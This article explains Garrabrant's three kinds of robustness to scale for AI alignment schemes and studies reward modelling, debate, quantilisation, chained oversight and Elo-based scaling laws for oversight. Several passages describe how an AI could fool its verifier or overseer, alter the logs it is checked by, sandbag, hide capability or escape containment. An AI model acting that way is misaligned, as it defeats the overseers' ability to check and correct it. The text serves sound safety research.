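# Robustness to scaling up, scaling down and relative scale in AI alignment schemes

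## The three ways a scheme can depend on capability

An alignment scheme is a procedure for making an AI system do what its developers or users intend, and it can depend on the AI's capability in three ways. A set of rules may hold only while the AI is too weak to find a way around them. A plan that hands the AI part of the work may succeed only if the AI does that part very well. An arrangement in which one model checks another may need the two to stay about equally strong. *Robustness to Scale*, a February 2018 post by Scott Garrabrant, calls a scheme that avoids these dependencies robust to scaling up, to scaling down and to relative scale, respectively. Researchers disagree about which of the three properties matters most.

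"Robustness" has a wider meaning elsewhere in AI safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances, which includes withstanding malicious users. Garrabrant varies only the capability of the AI or of one of its parts.

### Schemes, overseers and capability

Researchers use "alignment" in competing senses. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes several, including one in which an aligned system reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. The sense used here is closer to that of *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which addresses how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions and sets aside whose intentions should count.

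Capability means how well a system can do a task. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly defines intelligence as "ability to accomplish goals". Leike and colleagues list several ways developers can raise capability, including the choice of learning algorithm, the number of training steps, the size of the model and how far ahead it plans. They also observe that a stronger agent is more likely to produce surprising unintended behaviour but is also better at avoiding unsafe situations.

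The overseer is the human, weaker model, or human assisted by models that evaluates the AI's behaviour. Oversight gets hard when the AI outperforms its overseer at the task, and the field of scalable oversight studies this case. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the field has made progress in limited scenarios, but there is no documented case of a frontier AI company using the field's protocols in production.

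Four schemes will serve as test cases.

- **Reward modelling.** Developers train one model, the reward model, to predict human judgements, and then train a second model, the policy, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Leike and colleagues rest the approach partly on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.
- **Amplification.** In the version that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) propose in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, a human expert splits a question into subquestions, passes these to several copies of the current model, and combines the replies into an answer. Developers then train the model to reproduce the answers of the whole team (a step called distillation) and repeat the process with the improved model.
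- **Debate.** Two models argue for their answers in front of a judge, and each earns reward only for winning. The scheme depends on a claim that Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) make in *AI safety via debate*: in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.
- **Interpretability.** Researchers try to work out the mechanisms inside a neural network well enough to predict what it will do. Among the uses that Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) list in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* is monitoring AI systems for signs of cognition related to dangerous behaviour, which would let an overseer judge a model by more than its outputs.

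### Scaling up

A scheme is robust to scaling up if it does not depend on the AI being too weak to defeat it. Garrabrant suggests checking this by asking what would happen if the AI actually maximised whatever it is optimising for.

He describes two ways to fail. In the first, developers assume that the AI will use one particular method for its task, but a more capable version discovers another method, which they had not foreseen and which is disastrous. In the second, developers give the AI an incentive to do one thing and add restrictions so that the best way of doing it has a side effect they like. Once the AI is more capable, it finds a way around the restrictions.

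An invented case illustrates the second failure. A purchasing system earns reward for keeping a warehouse stocked at low cost, and its developers block every order above $10,000 until the system has written a justification for a manager. The developers like the justifications because they keep managers informed. A weak system writes them because it has found no other way to get a large order through. A stronger system discovers that it can place two hundred orders of $9,900 instead, without justifying any of them. The incentives have not changed, because the system was never rewarded for writing justifications.

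*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Garrabrant and Abram Demski of open problems in the theory of agents, connects scaling up with Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control. An AI's target may match what its developers want over the ordinary range of actions but diverge from it at the extremes. Under weak optimisation, the developers may see no sign of trouble. When the system becomes strong enough to reach the extremes, its behaviour can change sharply and with little warning, so good test results at one level of capability are weak evidence of how it will behave at the next.

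### Scaling down

A scheme is robust to scaling down if it does not depend on the AI being very capable. Garrabrant does not ask that the system keep working, because it can hardly do its job once it has lost its capability. He writes that developers can perhaps design it so that it "fails gracefully".

Garrabrant's example is a system that predicts humans and uses the predictions to decide what to do. At the limit of capability, the predictions are completely accurate, and the system takes only actions that the predicted humans would approve of. A less capable version may predict the humans incorrectly, and if the design stacks many predicted humans together, the errors may multiply. The example ends with a system that optimises for "some seeming random goal". Amplification, which also builds answers out of other answers, raises the same concern.

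In the example, the AI itself carries out most of the alignment scheme, a feature that the research company Conjecture identified in *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022). The AI has to find out what people want before it can act on it. A weaker AI therefore makes the scheme less effective as well as the product less useful, and the developers cannot count on the AI's weakness to keep them safe.

By the standard for graceful failure in *Embedded Agency*, a scaled-down system may stop being useful but should fail safely and without unnecessary costs. A human-predictor would meet this standard if it recognised its own unreliability and took no action, but not if it kept acting with full confidence on garbled predictions. Demski and Garrabrant suggest asking whether a system that is safe when it maximises some function exactly is still safe when it only approximates that function. For example,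 a system could be safe if it learned human values very precisely, but grow steadily more misaligned as the approximation got coarser.

Garrabrant asks in his opening sentences that a proposal be robust, "or at least fail gracefully", when its level of capability changes in any of the three ways, not only when it is scaled down.

### Relative scale

A scheme is robust to relative scale if it does not depend on its parts staying similarly capable. Garrabrant says this dependence is easiest to see when the parts are adversaries. For example, one part of an AI might suggest plans while another part, the verifier, looks for problems in them. If developers scale up only the part that suggests plans, it may find plans that are optimised to exploit the verifier's weaknesses.

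Some arithmetic shows how quickly this can happen. The numbers are illustrative and come from no experiment. Let 0.1% of the plans that the suggester could draw be bad plans that fool the verifier, and let the verifier score those plans above all others. The suggester draws N plans independently of one another, and the system carries out the plan with the highest score. Each draw has a probability of 0.999 of missing the bad plans, so all N draws miss them with probability 0.999^N. The chance that the search turns up at least one is

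1 − 0.999^N.

The bad plans score highest, so the system carries one out whenever the search finds one. The formula therefore also gives the chance of a bad outcome, which is shown in the middle column of the table. The right-hand column shows the same chance for a verifier that makes a tenth as many mistakes.

| Plans searched (N) | Chance of a bad plan if 0.1% fool the verifier | Chance of a bad plan if 0.01% fool the verifier |
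|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

All the way down the middle column, the verifier is wrong about one plan in a thousand, and only the size of the search grows. A developer who tested the verifier on randomly chosen plans would measure 99.9% reliability every time. For a small error rate p and a search over N plans, the chance of a bad plan is close to 1 − e^(−pN), so the risk depends on the product of p and N. To hold the risk steady when the search grows tenfold, the verifier's error rate has to fall tenfold.

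The suggester in this calculation draws plans at random, with no intention of deceiving anyone. Garrabrant's wording also covers a suggester that aims at the verifier's weak points, which would need fewer tries. The result depends on the assumption about scores. If the bad plans got the same spread of scores as ordinary ones, the system would carry one out about 0.1% of the time however many plans it searched. *Embedded Agency* gives an everyday example in which a random pick from a large heap with one rotten apple is very likely safe, but someone who optimises as hard as possible might end up selecting from only bad apples.

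Demski and Garrabrant add two cases. One is a deliberately crude design for an agent with two subsystems. The first tries to form accurate beliefs, and the second uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the second becomes too capable relative to the first, it may try to fool the first, because a false belief that things are going well satisfies it as much as a true one. The other case is a generative adversarial network, in which two neural networks train against each other. One produces imitations of real data, and the other tries to tell the imitations from the real data. If either gets too strong, training can fail because there is no longer any signal to learn from.

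Garrabrant wrote about subsystems of a single AI, but the same question arises between an AI and an outside overseer. A human who approves or rejects a model's plans has the same role as the verifier in the table, and the human does not automatically become more capable when developers train a better model.

### Fast changes, and schemes that are not robust

Garrabrant worries about plans that do not seem strongly robust to scale, partly because he has the sense that AI is very early on a logistic capabilities curve. Such a curve starts almost flat, steepens, and levels off near a ceiling, so nearly all of the rise comes after the early stage. If the curve took one year to climb from 1% of its ceiling to 2%, it would reach 50% about five and a half years later. Garrabrant therefore expects large differences in capability to arrive quickly at some point, and expects someone to build scaled-up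 and partially scaled-up versions of today's systems.

He offers this as an impression, without data. Abrupt changes do occur in particular fields. The executive summary of the 2026 Singapore Consensus reports that new cyber capabilities abruptly increased the number of real-world vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1000%. But a count of software vulnerabilities cannot show whether progress in AI as a whole follows a logistic curve, or where on that curve it stands.

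Garrabrant writes that the post's purpose is "to communicate, not to persuade", and he does not ask researchers to discard every scheme that fails a test. He thinks robustness to scale is very difficult to achieve, and allows that developers may end up relying on schemes that lack it. In that case, he says, they should know that the schemes lack it and "be careful not to push them too far". *Embedded Agency* goes slightly further and says that anyone who uses such a scheme needs strong reason to think that they are at the right scale.

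Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015 and Demski and Garrabrant discuss, is one formal way to avoid pushing optimisation too far. A quantiliser ranks options from a trusted source and picks at random from the top fraction f. If the average error across the trusted source is at most c, the expected overestimate of the chosen option is at most c/f. In the illustrative example above, where 0.1% of plans are bad and score highest, a random pick from the top 10% is bad 1% of the time, and a random pick from the top 1% is bad 10% of the time. Taking the highest-scoring of 10,000 draws almost guarantees a bad plan.

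The method's weakness is that f can be adjusted. Changing it in one direction seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the method fails, possibly all at once. Developers have reasons to do this. Joseph Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that developers will probably be under strong pressure to make the leading systems more capable, and that safety strategies which rely on limiting capability risk becoming outdated as the technology advances.

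## What is being scaled, and which of the three tests matters

"Scale" can mean the strength of optimisation, the AI's capability, the overseer's capability, or how well people carry out the scheme. The first two can change separately. For example, a developer who lowers the fraction f in a quantiliser makes it optimise harder without making the model that ranks the options more capable. Some of the disagreement about Garrabrant's three tests comes from people varying different things.

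### Four quantities

Optimisation strength is how hard an AI searches for a high score with the capability it has. Developers can raise it without further training, for example by having the same model generate more plans, as in the earlier table of plans and verifiers.

The overseer's capability is how well it evaluates the AI's behaviour, and a larger model does not automatically do this better. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, a study of attacks on language models across several classification tasks, found that larger models were not consistently better at withstanding attacks unless they had explicit safety training. Larger models did learn from fewer examples in adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. A team that replaces its overseer with a bigger model may therefore find it as easy to fool as the old one until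 they train it to resist attacks.

People can also carry out a scheme well or badly. A team may plan for experts to review every answer but have time for only one in five. The AI and the experts are still as capable as the plan assumed, but the scheme is weaker than described.

### Pairs of capabilities

The pair (AI, overseer) represents the capabilities of the AI and its overseer. The developers designed the scheme for the levels (1, 1), and each of Garrabrant's tests is a different move away from that point.

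| New pair | What has changed | Test |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | Both are twice as capable | Scaling up |
| (0.5, 0.5) | Both are half as capable | Scaling down |
| (2, 1) | The AI is twice as capable and the overseer is the same | Relative scale |

Nobody has a scale that gives "twice as capable" an exact meaning for every task, so the numbers only show what changes.

Moving from (1, 1) to (2, 2) can make a scheme less safe, even though neither side has gained on the other, because the AI may have options that it lacked at the lower level. Suppose the overseer checks the AI by reading a log of its actions, and the AI can alter the log at (2, 2) but not at (1, 1). At (2, 2) the overseer is twice as good at reading logs, but the log it reads may be false.

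The ratio between the two numbers is also an incomplete guide, since (1, 0.5) and (2, 1) have the same ratio but describe different situations. In (1, 0.5), the overseer has become worse, perhaps because reviewers have less time for each answer, but the AI is no more capable than before. In (2, 1), the AI may fool its overseer about as often and do more damage each time.

If the overseer is a human without help from any model, the overseer's number stays at 1, because human ability hardly changes between one generation of models and the next. Doubling the AI's capability therefore moves the pair to (2, 1) rather than (2, 2). The tests for scaling up and for relative scale then coincide, because every gain in the AI's capability is also a gain over the overseer. Scaling down remains a separate test. At (0.5, 1) the human has the advantage, and the scheme is at risk only if it needs the AI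 to do something well.

Scaling up and relative scale also differ when models help the overseer, because the overseer's capability then rises with the AI's. Suppose that an AI of capability a raises a human overseer from 1 to 1 + 0.5a, a formula chosen only for its simplicity. At a = 2 the AI and the overseer are level. The overseer reaches 6 at a = 10 and 51 at a = 100. The ratio of the AI's capability to the overseer's rises from 1 to 1.67 to 1.96 and always stays below 2, while the difference grows from 0 to 4 to 49. Whether this arrangement is robust to relative scale depends on which of those measures determines whether oversight succeeds, and on whether the AI helps honestly.

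### Imagining the limit

Garrabrant's check for scaling up is to imagine that the AI fully maximised its objective. This can expose a fault long before a real system could exploit it. The purchasing system described earlier earns reward for keeping a warehouse stocked at low cost. A perfect maximiser of that reward would refuse to ship anything to customers, because a warehouse that ships nothing stays full at no cost. The developers can see this without predicting how clever the system will become.

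Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes a harsher check in *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016). An AI passes if it would stay aligned, avoid catastrophe or fail safely after suddenly learning every fact and gaining the power to bring about any outcome just by choosing it. Yudkowsky wants developers to treat any destructive behaviour they predict in this scenario as a bug, however unlikely the scenario is. In his analogy, NASA discovers that its code would crash and blow up a rocket's engines if four planets lined up. Even if the planets would not line up for a hundred years, the engineers would conclude that the program handles some general case wrongly.

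Yudkowsky's reason is that developers would find it hard to be extremely confident about the upper limit of an advanced AI's power, so he does not want safety to rest on guesses about what the AI cannot discover or do. In one common plan, programmers watch for unexpected gains in power and press a pause button, which works only if the gains come slowly enough for people to react. Yudkowsky would instead have the AI itself detect new capabilities and pause until a programmer approves their use. He also prefers a list of permitted plans to a list of forbidden ones, because if many strange new options suddenly open up, the forbidden list will not cover them, while an AI restricted to permitted plans will leave them alone until its users extend the list.

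His approach still uses estimates of capability as a second line of defence. Developers might build an AI that does not want unapproved contact with the outside world and also put its hardware in a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals, in case the design fails.

In the pair notation, the AI's number goes to infinity in the omnipotence test and the human's stays at 1. A system can pass this test and still fail when scaled down. Garrabrant's predictor of humans, for example, has problems only when its knowledge is incomplete.

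Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, reduces scaling up and scaling down to two questions in a comment on Garrabrant's post. He asks whether a proposal fails in the limit where the AI is optimal, and whether it succeeds only in that limit. Researchers often assume an optimal AI to simplify the problem. The first question fits that approach, and asking the second is a way to look for problems the simplification may have hidden.

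If Shimi's two questions are read literally, no scheme can fail both, because one that works only in the limit does work there. But a scheme can fail Garrabrant's tests for both scaling up and scaling down. Suppose a scheme needs an AI with a capability above 3, so that it can help its overseer, and below 8, because a more capable AI could deceive the overseer. The scheme breaks in the limit, so it does not work only in the limit, but it also fails at a capability of 2. Shimi says that his questions may not capture all of Garrabrant's meaning, and schemes that work only within a range of capabilities are one example of what they miss.

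### Is scaling down a serious worry?

One commenter on Garrabrant's post is less interested in scaling down than in scaling up. The commenter sees no strong reason for concern if developers can verify by experiment that a component is well above the level at which the whole system would fail. Another commenter says that machine learning researchers more often think about scaling down and relative scale, because these problems come up more frequently today and are harder to fix.

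There is a good case for treating scaling up and scaling down differently, because it is much harder to show that a model is not too capable than to show that it is capable enough. A model that completes a task has shown that it can do it, but a model that fails may have been given poor instructions or may have held back on purpose. Developers need only a lower bound on the AI's capability to set aside the worry about scaling down, but they need an upper bound to set aside the worry about scaling up, and Yudkowsky does not want to rely on that kind of estimate. Relative scale requires an upper bound on the AI's capability and a lower bound on the overseer's.

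A lower bound is useful only to developers who know what level the scheme needs, and that level may be very high. For example, a predictor of humans might combine 100 predictions with independent errors and fail if any one of them is wrong. If each prediction is 99% accurate, all 100 are right only 37% of the time. This rises to 90% if each is 99.9% accurate, and to 99% if each is 99.99% accurate. Developers who measured 99% accuracy on individual predictions might wrongly think they had a comfortable margin.

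A scaled-down AI may also need outside help to fail gracefully. A third commenter compares it to a guard dog, which might bite a police officer whom a human would recognise by the uniform. The owner can train the dog to recognise police or keep it on a leash. The commenter suggests that humans or more powerful AIs could similarly hold back a weak AI until they have verified its actions. This works only while the overseer is more capable than the AI, so safety then depends on their relative scale instead of on the AI's own capability.

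### Small steps and asymmetric games

The commenter who plays down scaling down is ambivalent about relative scale, because developers can often get strong evidence about relative capabilities and have fairly good theoretical reasons as well. As an extreme example, the commenter mentions a scheme that probably requires only that a model after N+1 gradient updates is not much better than the same model after N updates. (A gradient update is one small adjustment to a model's parameters during training.)

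Suppose the model from one update ago oversees the current model, and each update raises capability by 0.01%. After 10,000 updates, the model is about 2.7 times as capable as it was at the start, but still only 0.01% more capable than its overseer.

A reply in the thread raises the case of asymmetric games, in which the two sides do different jobs. One side might propose plans while the other looks for faults in them, and training may improve the proposer faster. The assumption about small steps then has two readings:

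- **The same job before and after the update.** The new model is not much better at proposing plans than the old model was. This is plausible, but it is no evidence about how well the old model finds faults.
- **Different jobs.** The new model is not much better at proposing plans than the old model is at finding faults. This would protect the overseer, but the smoothness of training gives little reason to believe it.

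If each update in the example instead improved proposing by 0.02% and fault-finding by 0.01%, no single update would make much difference to either skill. But after 10,000 updates, proposing would be about 7.4 times as good as at the start and fault-finding about 2.7 times as good, so the proposer would have pulled ahead by a factor of 2.7.

The commenter agrees that asymmetric games are the interesting case and that such a weak assumption is rarely enough. Only the appeal to measurement remains from the original position. Developers would have to track both skills throughout training and could not infer from the size of the steps that the two sides are equally skilled. Experiments on debate give some evidence of how far a single model's skills diverge when it plays two roles.

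Shimi doubts that relative scale is as fundamental as scaling up and scaling down, though he grants that some proposals might depend on a version of it. He sees no reason to expect that the parts of a system will in general differ much in power, especially in adversarial training, where developers train both parts by the same approach. The point about asymmetric games counts against his doubt, since one training method can work better for one job than for another. In generative adversarial networks, which are also trained adversarially, an imbalance can ruin the training. Shimi's reason does not apply when the overseer is an unaided human, because nobody trains the human alongside the model.

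A similar argument took place in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* on the reference site Arbital. One commenter asks whether the test requires a system to be safe even if one subsystem becomes omniscient while the others do not. The commenter would like this property but calls it "pretty ambitious", and does not expect massive disparities to go unnoticed in normal operation. The reply is that a system is badly designed if it becomes unsafe when subsystem A gets much smarter than subsystem B, and that it should detect when A is getting too far ahead and then limit A, suspend itself or otherwise fail safely.

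The commenter expected some to ask why anyone should believe the real gap is small enough if a scheme fails when the gap is large enough. The commenter does not find this objection compelling when developers can say fairly precisely how small the gap has to be.

Both positions need a figure for the largest safe gap and a way to measure the actual gap. The commenter would use the figure to judge whether a design is acceptable. The reply suggests building the measurement into the design, so that a wrong forecast leads to a shutdown instead of an accident. That is safer, but it fails if subsystem A can hide its capability from the part that measures it.

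### Scaling down the scheme instead of the AI

Shimi at first saw little value in robustness to scaling down. In *Robustness to Scaling Down*, written at Conjecture in 2022, he recalls that it felt like a criticism of people whose solutions worked in the limit, when nobody had anything close to such a solution. He changed his mind when he began applying the test to reductions, arguments that solving one subproblem would be enough to solve alignment. A critic can test a reduction by supposing that people solve the subproblem well but imperfectly, and checking whether the conclusion still follows. This doesn't require imagining a weaker AI.

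Shimi applies the test to the claim that interpretability alone would be enough, and to the argument that researchers need only learn to align one AI with one person, because that AI could then work out how to align many AIs with many people better than they could. He accepts that this argument makes sense if researchers fully solve the one-person problem. But a full solution would be an AI that learns and pursues the person's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what the person would want if they knew more and reasoned better. Shimi finds it far more plausible that researchers will first get an AI that does what its user asks "without killing me", and that this will be all they have when they need to align many AIs with many people. Most of the people he has seen defend the argument work mainly on this less ambitious kind of AI.

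A reader objected that Garrabrant's definition concerns an imperfect AI, while Shimi's interpretability example concerns an imperfect alignment method. The reader could imagine methods that tolerate a flawed AI but found it hard to imagine one that tolerates flaws in itself. Shimi agreed that he had changed the definition. He replied that in Garrabrant's example the AI's flaws become flaws in the scheme, and that his own version extends the idea to schemes the AI does not run. He also distinguished a flawed method from one that falls short of its strongest form. He objected that reductions require solving an extremely ambitious version of the subproblem, which nobody has good reason to be confident of doing.

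The reader was right that Shimi varies a different quantity from Garrabrant. Developers can carry out a monitoring scheme at half strength on an AI of any capability, and improving the AI does not fix the monitoring. Shimi's version is better for challenging an argument that a line of research would be enough if it succeeded completely. Garrabrant's is more useful for a design whose AI may turn out weaker than its developers expected.

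### Schemes that need to work only up to a point

A scheme does not have to work on an omnipotent AI if developers will never use it on one. They could align a less capable AI with a scheme that would fail at high capability, then have that AI help them find a better scheme before they build more capable systems.

Carlsmith develops a plan of this kind in the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He aims for AI labour that safely does all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP", borrowing the phrase "minimum viable product" from Jan Leike.

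Carlsmith argues that the research AI is a better target than an aligned superintelligence. The research AI is no harder to build, so if humans could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the research AI and then use its help to build the superintelligence. His plan therefore works whenever the direct plan does. It may also work if humans can build the research AI unaided but not the superintelligence.

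The research AI need not be superintelligent, and humans can keep supervising it. This setup could be close to (1, 1), with an AI about as good at research as the experts who check it. Carlsmith still sees ways in which checking the AI's work is harder than checking a human colleague's. Experts often have good evidence that a colleague is trying to produce good research, and such evidence may be harder to get for an AI. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good. Carlsmith is more optimistic about research that people can check through experiments or formal methods than about conceptual research, which they mostly have to check by thinking about it.

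Let L be the lowest capability at which an AI can do the research, and U the capability at which the scheme for keeping it safe stops working. The plan needs L to be lower than U. Carlsmith expects that any AI capable of causing a loss of control could also do top-level alignment research, which gives some reason for hope. Someone would then probably have capable enough AIs for at least some period before a loss of control. But a safety scheme could fail well before that point, because an AI that cannot escape human control may still be able to get bad research past its reviewers.

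Developers also need to know whether their AI has passed U, which again requires an upper bound on its capability. Carlsmith discusses AIs that intentionally withhold research at the level of top experts, a behaviour known as sandbagging. Such an AI could pass U while its test results stayed below it.

Developers also have limited time. If capability doubles every d months, an AI takes d × log₂(U/L) months to get from L to U. If capability doubles every six months and U is four times L, developers would have one year to do the research and replace the scheme. They would have less if they also used AI labour to speed up capabilities research. Carlsmith considers it a serious possibility that developers reach the research AI but do not give it enough time, computing power or staff, and he thinks restraint in developing capabilities remains extremely important.

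If a plan is safe only below U, its safety case depends on an upper bound on capability, which is what Yudkowsky's test is meant to rule out. Developers could remove part of this conflict by adopting his design for pausing, in which an AI stops whenever it gains an unapproved capability. If the AI detects its own gains reliably, it would stay below U without anyone having to forecast how fast it will improve.

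Some people doubt that the plan would work. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), which deliberately leaves out hedges and caveats, claims that an "AI scientist" will not solve AI safety. Carlsmith himself allows that no amount of research at the level of top human experts may be enough. In that case, developers would have to refrain from building superintelligence or look for ways to enhance human researchers, such as emulating human brains on computers.

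One commenter on Garrabrant's post, who draws on the study of complex systems, would be wary even of schemes that look robust, because properties that seem independent of scale usually hold only across some orders of magnitude. If that is true of alignment, even a scheme that seems to have no U probably has one, and it matters whether developers know what determines it. Another commenter, who works on oracles (AIs that only answer questions), describes designs that are robust to scale as long as the assumptions about the AI's isolation hold, so developers who use them at least know which assumptions to watch.

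## How the chance of successful oversight depends on the capability gap

Developers who rely on an AI not being too much more capable than its overseer need to know how large the gap can get before oversight stops working. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) try to quantify this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They model oversight as a game between two players of unequal ability, measure how often each side wins, and calculate whether a chain of overseers could work when the gap is too wide for one.

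### Oversight as a game

One player is the overseer and the other is the AI it oversees. The overseer wins if it catches what the AI is trying to get past it or, in a debate, if it picks the right answer. Each player has an Elo rating, a skill number that chess players use to predict results. If the overseer's rating is E_o and the AI's is E_a, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_a − E_o)/400)).

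An overseer with the same rating as the AI has a 50% chance of success. That chance falls to 24% if the AI is rated 200 points higher, 9% at 400 points and 1% at 800. Every extra 400 points multiplies the odds against the overseer by ten.

An earlier example left open whether the success of oversight depends on the ratio of two capabilities or the difference between them. The Elo formula uses only the difference between ratings, but ratings are logarithmic. If a player's strength is s = 10^(E/400), an overseer of strength s_o beats an AI of strength s_a with probability s_o/(s_o + s_a), which depends only on the ratio of their strengths. In the earlier example, the AI was always less than twice as capable as the overseer it helped. If those capabilities were strengths in this sense, the overseer would win more than a third of its games however capable the AI became.

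### From general ability to skill at the game

A model that is good at most things may still be a poor overseer, so Engels and colleagues give each model two ratings for every game, one for each role. They expect both ratings to follow the same kind of curve as general ability rises. The curve is flat at first, because a toddler who cannot make legal chess moves loses every game, and so does a slightly cleverer one. It then rises in a straight line until the player plays as well as possible, where it flattens again. Two players who have mastered tic-tac-toe, for example, will always draw, however intelligent they are.

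For a general rating x, with the rise starting at x₁ and ending at x₂, the curve is

game rating = c + m × [max(0, x − x₁) − max(0, x − x₂)].

Here c is the rating on the lower plateau, and the slope m is the number of points a player gains in the game for each point of general ability.

Scaling down is harmful when it leaves the overseer on the lower plateau, below x₁. There, the overseer cannot do its job, and small improvements do not help. Developers who tested only weak overseers would see no trend, and might wrongly conclude that a more capable overseer would be no better. The adversary's lower plateau is harmless, because an AI that is too weak to play the adversary is also too weak to win.

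An upper plateau for the AI would mean that further gains in capability do not help it beat the overseer. This protection applies only within the rules of the game, so it would not cover an AI that learns to alter the log its overseer reads, as in an earlier example.

The two slopes matter for relative scale because they determine how the overseer's chance of winning changes as both players improve. Suppose both are on the rising part of their curves and gain 400 points of general ability. If their slopes are equal, the overseer's chance stays the same. If the overseer's slope is 1 and the AI's is 0.5, the overseer gains 200 points on the AI, which raises its chance of winning an even game from 50% to 76%. If the slopes are reversed, its chance falls to 24%. If the overseer is an unaided human, only the AI's slope matters.

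Engels and colleagues first checked the shape of the curve on Counting-to-21, a game with a known solution. Two players take turns counting up from 1, saying one to four numbers each turn, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by saying "1" and then stopping at 6, 11 and 16. All three phases appeared in the results, and among the most capable models the first player's ratings were uniformly higher, as expected from the solution. The check supports the general shape, but a game that can be solved with a short rule must have an upper plateau, while oversight may not have one.

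### Debate and three other games

Engels and colleagues measured a model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The tested models' ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377. The researchers had the models play each other in both roles, found the game ratings that best fitted the results, and plotted these against the Arena ratings.

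In the debate game, two models argued for opposing answers to a question over three rounds, and a third model judged. The questions came from four datasets, and the judge could not see their source texts. Judges' ratings rose with their general ability, while debaters' ratings stayed flat as theirs increased. If that pattern held everywhere, developers could make the debaters more capable without making the judge's job harder, so debate would be robust to the form of relative scale that worries people most.

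The other games gave mixed results. In Mafia, a party game in which villagers try to identify a hidden killer, both sides' ratings rose with general ability, but the overseers' rose faster. The overseers also improved faster in Wargames, a simulated attempt by an AI to escape containment, although the trend for the AIs was much less clear. In Backdoor Code, an AI hides a fault in a program and the overseer has to spot it. The AIs' ratings were lower than the overseers' but rose faster, so the AIs would eventually overtake the overseers if both trends continued.

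There is some reason to doubt that these gains would continue. More capable AIs produced working backdoors more often, but the overseer was no more likely to miss a working backdoor written by a more capable AI. The share of attempts that work cannot exceed 100%, so this source of improvement must run out. The AIs would then need to get better at concealment to keep gaining on their overseers, and the experiment found no sign of this.

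### Chained oversight

If an AI is too capable for a trusted overseer to supervise directly, the overseer could start with a model only slightly more capable than itself. If that oversight succeeds, developers trust the model and use it to oversee the next one, and so on up to the original AI. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Amplification is one way to build this chain of overseers.

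Let G be the general gap, the difference in general ability between the target and the first overseer. Let D be the domain gap, the target's rating in the AI's role minus the first overseer's rating in the overseer's role. Suppose both slopes are 1. The two curves are then parallel lines, and an AI leads an overseer of equal general ability by D − G points. A chain of n steps divides the general gap into n equal parts, so each overseer faces an AI with G/n more points of general ability than its own. The AI's lead at every step is therefore

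D − G + G/n.

The Elo formula converts this lead into the probability p that the overseer succeeds at one step. The chain works only if all n steps succeed, which has probability pⁿ if the steps are independent.

In the first case in the table, G is 1600 and D is 400. A single overseer faces a lead of 400 and succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps, the lead becomes 400 − 1600 + 800 = −400, so each overseer has a 91% chance of success. Both succeed 83% of the time.

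| Number of steps | G = 1600, D = 400 | G = 400, D = 0 | G = 400, D = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 3% |
| 2 | 83% | 58% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 94% | 56% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 96% | 52% | 0.05% |

In the first case, extra steps help up to the ninth, when the chance of successful oversight peaks at 97.5%. In the middle case, a second step helps a little and a third reverses some of that gain. In the last case, every extra step lowers the chance.

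At equal general ability, the overseer leads by G − D, which is 1200 points in the first case, 400 in the second and −200 in the third, where the AI has the advantage. Adding steps can remove the AI's lead in general ability but cannot change this built-in advantage. When the overseer has it, smaller steps can make each game easy enough to compensate for having to win more of them. In the third case, the overseer is at a disadvantage even against an AI no more capable than itself, so a longer chain only adds games that it will probably lose.

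A short calculation confirms this. Let r = 10^((D−G)/400), the odds that an AI beats an overseer of equal general ability, and let t = 10^(G/400), the factor by which the full general gap multiplies those odds. An n-step chain succeeds with probability 1/(1 + r·t^(1/n))ⁿ. Multiplying out the denominator shows that it is at least 1 + rⁿt. If r is 1 or more, this is at least 1 + rt, the denominator for a single step, so no chain is more likely to succeed than a single overseer.

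A chain can lower the chance of successful oversight even when the overseer has an advantage at equal ability. If G is 400 and D is 300, that advantage is 100 points, but a second step lowers the chance from 15% to 13%.

Engels and colleagues report the counterintuitive result that oversight gets easier if G increases while D stays the same. With slopes of 1, D rises point for point with G, so D can stay the same only if the game changes to one that favours the overseer more. The result therefore doesn't mean that more capable AIs are easier to oversee in any particular game. If the game stays the same and the overseer's advantage is 400 points, the best chain succeeds 58% of the time at a general gap of 400, 33% at 800 and 11% at 1600. A single overseer would succeed 50%, 9% and 0.1% of the time. The chain's chance of success falls much more slowly, but each additional 400 points still multiplies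 it by about 0.58.

### Success rates at a 400-point gap

The slopes in the real games were not 1, so Engels and colleagues used their fitted lines and chose the best number of steps for each game. For a general gap of 400 points, they estimate success rates of 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The rates fall further for stronger AIs.

A judge choosing between two answers at random is right 50% of the time, so debate's 51.7% success rate is only 1.7 percentage points better than chance. That rate is for the best number of steps, so a single debate across the whole gap can do no better. Debate still looks far ahead of the other protocols, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites it as the one with the highest success rate at a fixed gap. The flat line for debaters is encouraging about what happens when they get stronger,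 but a weak judge may have very little skill to begin with.

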